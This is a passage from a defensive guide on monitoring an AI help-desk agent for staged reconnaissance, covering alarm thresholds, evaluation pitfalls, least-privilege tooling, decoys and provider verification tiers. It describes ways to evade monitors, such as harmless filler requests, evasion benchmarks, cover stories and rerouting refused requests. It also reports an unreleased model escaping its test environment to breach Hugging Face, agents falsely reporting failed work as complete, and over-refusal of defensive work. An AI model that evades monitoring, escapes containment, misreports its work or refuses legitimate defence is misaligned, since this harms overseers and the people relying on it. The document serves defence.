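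Acting on every alarm therefore wastes effort, and ignoring them all makes the monitor useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes this point about conventional detectors and proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to their signals. An agent's operator can also wait for more evidence before involving a person. For the alarms in the first row of the table, for instance, software could check the device and incident records and pass on only alarms with both an unfamiliar device and no matching incident. At the rates assumed in the earlier example, and if these signs are independent of each other and of the monitor's score, about 76 real alarms and 500 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 0.09% to 13%, but the system would miss 18 more attacks.

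An AI provider without access to its customers' records can't make all of these checks, but it can still choose the threshold based on how many alarms its staff can review. With a million sessions a year, or about 2,740 a day, a team that can review ten alarms a day needs a false-positive rate of about 0.36%. The provider can find the threshold for that rate using only scores from ordinary traffic, without guessing how common attacks are. It does need such a guess to estimate how many of the ten alarms will be real.

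### Testing a monitor on the operator's own agent

Published scores can help an operator choose which monitors to try, but the operator has to set the threshold using data from their own agent and users. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes ten common mistakes in testing machine learning for security, which it says occur even in papers at top conferences. The mistakes include letting information from the test data influence the monitor's design, choosing the threshold on the same data used for the final score, ignoring how rare attacks are, and testing only in the laboratory. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists all ten and recommends studying them before designing an experiment.

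Testers should start by writing a harmless match for each series of requests in which an intruder collects facts. In the match, an honest employee asks for the same facts in the same order. Both series need realistic tickets, rotas and device records, because these may be the only differences between the two. If the harmless examples were about holiday requests and broken printers, a monitor could score well merely by recognising questions about servers. Yan and colleagues matched the topics of their harmless conversations to their attacks for the same reason.

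The operator can also use the matching to check the test. A monitor that reads only the text should have an AUC close to 0.5 on well-matched pairs. If its AUC is much higher, the two sets probably differ by accident, for example in writing style. The harmless series should include requests from new staff, security testers and people who reword refused requests. The operator should record the false-positive rate for each group, because a monitor with an acceptable average rate can still flag the security team every day.

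Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. A monitor that catches 27 of 30 staged attacks has a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. Confirming a low false-positive rate takes far more data. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless series, the operator can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless series with no false alarms.

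The operator should divide the material into one part for developing the monitor, one for setting the threshold (the calibration set) and one for the final measurement. The threshold must then stay fixed, even if a different value would look better on the final part. It's safer to divide by user than by session, because one engineer's sessions resemble each other and could otherwise end up in different parts. Testers will rarely write enough harmless series for calibration by hand, but the operator can take the rest from ordinary logs. Attacks in those logs are rare enough to have little effect on a threshold that flags many more sessions than there are attacks.

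Before trusting the scores, the operator should count how many distinct scores the monitor produces. In one of Pramod and colleagues' runs, a wrong setting made the monitor use up its whole output allowance on reasoning before it gave a score. The software recorded the lowest score each time, and AUC fell from 0.967 to 0.500. The number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, so counting them would have revealed the fault without any labelled attacks.

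The next step is to add harmless requests as filler to the hostile series. The benchmark inserted one into about half of the gaps between harmful requests, and recall fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points with Gemma 4, but a patient attacker can add many more. The operator could test each series with no filler, then with one, five and twenty harmless requests between the hostile ones, and spread some of the series over several weeks. For each version, it helps to record whether the alarm came and how many facts the attacker had obtained by then, because an alarm after the sixth fact counts towards recall but protects very little.

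Some testers should also know how the monitor works and try to get past it. When Pramod and colleagues had a model reword parts of recorded attacks, at most 5 of 40 escaped detection in any run, but the model couldn't change what the agent had done. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed for evasion, in which the agent is the attacker and chooses its own actions. Twenty of those attacks escaped a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 in all ten trials. Testing with people who can choose new questions after each alarm will give a more realistic result than testing with reworded old ones.

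Finally, the monitor should run on real traffic for several weeks without blocking anyone, including during at least one outage, when engineers' questions look most like an intruder's. Reviewers read the alarms and a random sample of sessions that raised none. They check each one against outside records before judging it harmless, because the traffic may contain a real attack. Staff can also stage a few attacks without warning the reviewers, to test whether they act on a correct alarm when nearly all the others that week have been false. The operator should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool or the monitor gets a new model, since either change can shift the scores while the threshold stays the same.

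## Responding to suspicion and limiting what a probe can yield

Even a correct alarm may come after an intruder has learned several of the six facts from the help-desk agent. An operator can reduce the damage by making the agent's answers less useful to an attacker, which helps even if the monitor misses the intruder.

### Limits that apply to everyone

Some measures don't require anyone to judge a user's purpose. The simplest is to remove tools and data that the agent doesn't need. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* lists over-privileged tools among the routes to misuse. If the help-desk agent has no tool for testing connections, nobody can use the agent to find out which addresses the payment service can reach. The engineer then has to run that test from a terminal.

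Tools can also return only the field that a question needs. Someone who asks for the software version would then get it without the account name and log location that come with a full status report. Sometimes a tool can return a conclusion instead of a value. An engineer who asks which account a service runs under usually wants to know whether missing permissions caused a failure, so the tool could check this and answer yes or no. But some conclusions tell an attacker more than the value would, such as reporting that the software lacks a security update instead of giving its version number.

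The agent's software can hide paths and host names by replacing each one with a placeholder, such as "payment host 2", before the model sees it. The software restores the real name when the model makes a tool call, and the engineer can look up the placeholder in an internal directory. A user can still learn from the placeholders how many hosts there are and which ones connect. If the placeholders stay the same between sessions, a user can also combine answers from different days. Changing them every session prevents this, but two engineers working on the same outage would then have different names for the same machine.

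A model can't disclose a value it never received, so these measures are more reliable than telling it to keep the value secret. In the extraction tests described earlier, such instructions helped very little.

An agent can also refuse without explaining the rule, and give the same reply whether a file is missing or forbidden, so that a prober can't learn from a denial that the file exists. But an engineer who mistypes a path then can't tell whether the path is wrong or they lack permission.

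Finally, the log store and other services can check the user's own permissions on every call instead of relying on the agent to do so. A supplier with no right to see the payment service's logs then can't get them through the agent, however convincing their story is. This doesn't stop an intruder who has the engineer's password, because the services will give them the same access as the engineer.

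| Measure | Facts it removes | Cost to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Reachable addresses | Has to test connections by hand |
| Only the needed field or conclusion | Service account, and any log location that nobody asked for | May need several calls instead of one report |
| Placeholders | Real names of the log location, hosts and addresses | Has to look up labels |
| Unexplained refusals | What the agent must refuse, until someone finds out by trying | Doesn't know what to do by hand or whom to ask |
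| Services that check permissions | The first five facts, for users with no right to them | Gets locked out if on-call permissions are out of date |

An operator doesn't need to apply every measure to every fact. The reviewer marked three pairs: version and account, hosts and addresses, and log location and refusals. Removing one fact from each pair breaks all three. If the agent reports permission problems without naming the account, has no connection test, and uses a placeholder for the log location, the most anyone can collect is 001101 (version, hosts and refusals), which contains no marked pair. The agent can still read the logs for the engineer, and the engineer no longer triggers alarms based on those pairs during an outage. An attacker who already knows one of the removed facts from another source could still complete a pair.

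### Responses for growing suspicion

The agent still has to answer some questions, so the operator must decide how to treat a user who looks suspicious but is probably honest. A cheap response needs less evidence than an expensive one. If *p* is the probability that the user is an attacker, *C* is the cost of the response to an honest user, and *B* is the damage it would prevent if the user is an attacker, the response is worthwhile when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*. Rearranging gives

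*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

Suppose an attack would do the company as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes of work, and either an extra login check or a four-hour account suspension would stop it completely. If the check takes an honest engineer one minute, it is worthwhile once the chance of an attack passes 0.1%. The suspension is worthwhile only above about 19%. In the earlier example, a session with an unfamiliar device and no matching incident had about a 14% chance of being an attack, which would justify the check but not the suspension. These estimates of harm and lost time are invented, and a four-hour suspension could do far more harm if the engineer is the only person who can repair the service.

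| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What a prober learns |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in general terms | Advice that may not fit the fault | Little, unless they can compare another account's answers |
| Ask for the purpose | A short delay | That the question is sensitive, and which stories work |
| Require verified identity or approval | A minute for a login check, possibly hours for an approval | Which facts the company protects |
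| Restrict tools | The engineer finishes the repair by hand | Roughly which request caused the restriction |
| Send to human review | A reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy | Nothing, if the review happens in the background |
| Suspend | The engineer loses the agent during an outage | That the operator has noticed them |

An agent can answer a suspicious request in general terms, for example by explaining where services of this kind usually keep their logs without saying where this one does. AI providers can also vary their models' answers by account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher risk, in which the model refuses a broader range of security requests.

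Asking the user for the purpose of a request proves little, but a reviewer can check the answer against the on-call rota. The agent should record the answer but not use it to decide whether the user is authorised.

Verifying identity with the engineer's hardware security key is probably the best response to the help-desk intruder, who has a stolen password but not the key. Approval by a colleague is a stronger check, but the colleague may be asleep at two in the morning.

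If the operator restricts or pauses the agent, it matters who can lift the restriction. When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised agent behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the company may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. Tasks run through the API stop instead. Asking the user makes sense when the agent has strayed from its instructions, but not when the user is the attacker.

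Human review can start before any of the visible responses, since the user need not know about it. But the agent keeps answering during a silent review, and if the reviewer takes an hour, an intruder can easily finish asking six questions.

### Decoy files and credentials

A decoy is a fake file, account or credential that honest users have no reason to touch. Decoys help detect reconnaissance because an attacker may collect information from an agent and use it where the agent's monitor can't see. A decoy credential still triggers an alarm when someone tries to log in with it.

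In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys against AI agents trying to steal records from a mock service. In the first experiment, Ghifiardi placed decoys alongside a real key that the service leaked. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them, found the real key and exported the records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then moved the decoy to the place where the real key had been and ran 60 sessions with a small model:

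| Setup | Agent exported the records | Defence cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak was enough to prevent every theft. The decoy added detection, which is still useful for identifying an attacker who might otherwise try something else. The task told the agent where to look, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could find the decoy on its own. With only 20 sessions per setup, the true theft rate with the leak closed could be as high as 16%.

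In a separate test, a client logged in to a decoy service, and within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, the defence had refused that client's next attempt to export records. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

However, honest agents can also use decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose a decoy key it found, and lost access. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) asserts that decoy tools in an agent's own tool list have 100% precision because no harmless request leads to them. Ghifiardi's result makes that hard to accept, although the decoy was a credential rather than a tool. The agents described earlier, which searched unrelated files after ordinary errors, might well use a decoy too. Ghifiardi recommends narrow, reversible responses, and the lab's defence blocked each client for only 15 minutes.

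Results from other decoy systems vary. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), AgentTrap placed decoys beside a vulnerable part of a website and lowered attackers' success from 95.8% to 79.2%. Another system, AgentSnare, led agents into a simulated machine and prevented any real break-in on 15 tasks, even when the attackers had three attempts. AgentTrap's modest effect fits Ghifiardi's finding that agents can ignore decoys placed beside a real weakness. Agents can also recognise decoy machines and skip them, according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026).

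Some researchers use false answers as decoys. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a system that misleads attackers who escalate over several turns. The system markedly reduced their success against four models, all now old, and preserved the quality of ordinary conversations. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) uses bait replies to find out what a user wants. A help-desk agent shouldn't give false answers about facts that engineers rely on, because a wrongly suspected engineer could spend an outage looking for logs in a place that doesn't exist. A decoy credential in an old configuration file is safer because no repair depends on it.

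### How AI providers handle dual-use requests

AI providers face the same problem with requests that help both attackers and defenders. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a training method that judges the model's output more than the user's apparent intent. Earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the request. OpenAI now penalises answers that break its safety rules, more heavily for more serious violations, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. The model can therefore give a general answer and leave out dangerous details.

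Judging each output separately works best when an answer has a dangerous part to leave out. The help-desk agent's answer about a version number has none, so this method misses reconnaissance for the same reason that a per-request filter does.

For security work, OpenAI has also added checks on the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot scheme in February 2026, and the company has since expanded it under the name Daybreak. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, whose identity checks appeared earlier, has had three tiers since October 2026. In early December 2026, the two schemes offered:

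| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defence, such as incident response and malware analysis |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attack testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defence, such as incident response and malware analysis |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attack testing and exploit development |
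| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attack testing of critical systems such as power grids |

The tier greatly affects what a model will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses most such requests. The test covered advanced attack techniques, so the 2.0% is weak evidence of how Blue affects everyday defensive work.

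Individuals can't currently get reduced refusals on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI, both models keep their standard safeguards under Blue, and only Red, which individuals can't currently apply for, reduces their refusals. Individuals who apply for Blue must verify their identity and register a physical security key. Even after approval, reduced refusals don't apply until someone turns them on.

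Guru and colleagues explain that Anthropic blocks requests for prohibited activity, such as ransomware development, and sends riskier dual-use work through its verification programme. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team reviews are taking longer. Both waits are too long for someone who applies during an incident.

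Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals because of a technical error in its process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain access.

Users still need permission to test a particular system under either scheme. Besides the advance approval for in-house tests mentioned earlier, Anthropic requires firms that work for clients to get its approval for each service they offer. OpenAI permits work on someone else's systems only with explicit authorisation. Both providers therefore depend on users to be honest about their targets, although a verified organisation has more to lose by lying than an anonymous account.

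### The cost to legitimate security work

Safeguards against attackers can also slow the people responding to an attack. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* calls this delay the safety penalty and argues that security teams can't tolerate it during an incident. Its main example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cisco Talos says an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

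Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in their investigation, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards blocked these requests, so they ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines.

Cisco Talos says the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face mentions no delay in its disclosure and says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the attacker's data and the stolen credentials also stayed inside the company. It recommends having such a model ready before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

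The problem extends beyond one breach. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models refused 12.2% of all defensive requests in the student competition described earlier, ranging from 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis but none for log analysis, so the engineer's questions about logs would probably have been answered, while work like Hugging Face's would probably have met refusals. Those models date from 2024, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders still face high refusal rates.

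When a model refuses a request, a person can reword it or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous defensive agent may instead fail silently and report the job as complete. Operators of such agents should therefore log refusals as failures and alert someone to them.

Attackers also have to work around refusals. A Cisco Talos study of attackers' logs found people inventing cover stories, restarting sessions and switching models when a model refused, so the company overstates the imbalance when it says that attackers face none of this penalty. But attackers can usually choose when to do this, unlike a defender in the middle of an incident.

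Its advice to measure refusal rates is sensible for any security team that relies on AI. It also suggests several ways to avoid refusals, including hosting a model privately, sharing one across an industry, or using a gateway that sends refused requests to a less restricted model. The gateway would be a serious mistake on an agent that anyone in the company can use, because it would send a prober's refused requests to a model more likely to answer them. Only the security team should have access to the gateway, and it should have its own monitoring in case someone steals an analyst's account.

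In a later newsletter, Cisco Talos takes a more moderate position. It doesn't oppose safeguards, but wants security teams to set their own and to be able to lift specific ones temporarily when authorised. This fits the range of responses above, in which checking identity or requiring approval can lead to an answer as well as a refusal.

### Explaining limits or hiding them

Honest users need to know what an agent won't do, but attackers can use the same information. In the earlier billing database example, when the agent names the finance team, it also tells the engineer whom to call. If the agent gives no reason, the engineer may keep rewording the request, which wastes time and looks like probing.

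Hiding the rules forces an attacker to discover them by trial and error, which leaves a series of refused requests for a monitor to find. But confused honest users leave similar records, and unclear refusals confuse more of them, which weakens the evidence. Operators also can't count on keeping the rules secret, since determined users can often recover the gist of an agent's instructions.

AI providers publish many of their rules but keep some of their checks private. OpenAI lists which models have reduced refusals at each tier and explains why approved users may still be blocked. It may also tell users that it has sent their request to a fallback model to reduce the risk of abuse. But its support staff can't give details of the checks behind a failed identity verification. Anthropic publishes the activities it prohibits at every tier and the evidence it wants from applicants. An attacker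 can read this too, but forging evidence such as an entry in a public registry is much harder than inventing a reason in a chat.

When asked to restart a database, a help-desk agent can say that it doesn't do restarts and provide a link to the request form, without revealing the user's suspicion score or which signal raised it. The team that approves restarts should confirm each request through another channel, because an intruder with an engineer's password can fill in the form.

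How much the agent can safely explain about its limits also depends on what else it discloses. If a placeholder hides the log location, a user who learns what the agent refuses no longer has both halves of a marked pair, so the agent can explain its limits to everyone. If the engineer needs the real location, the operator could restrict the full explanation to users who have passed the extra identity check.
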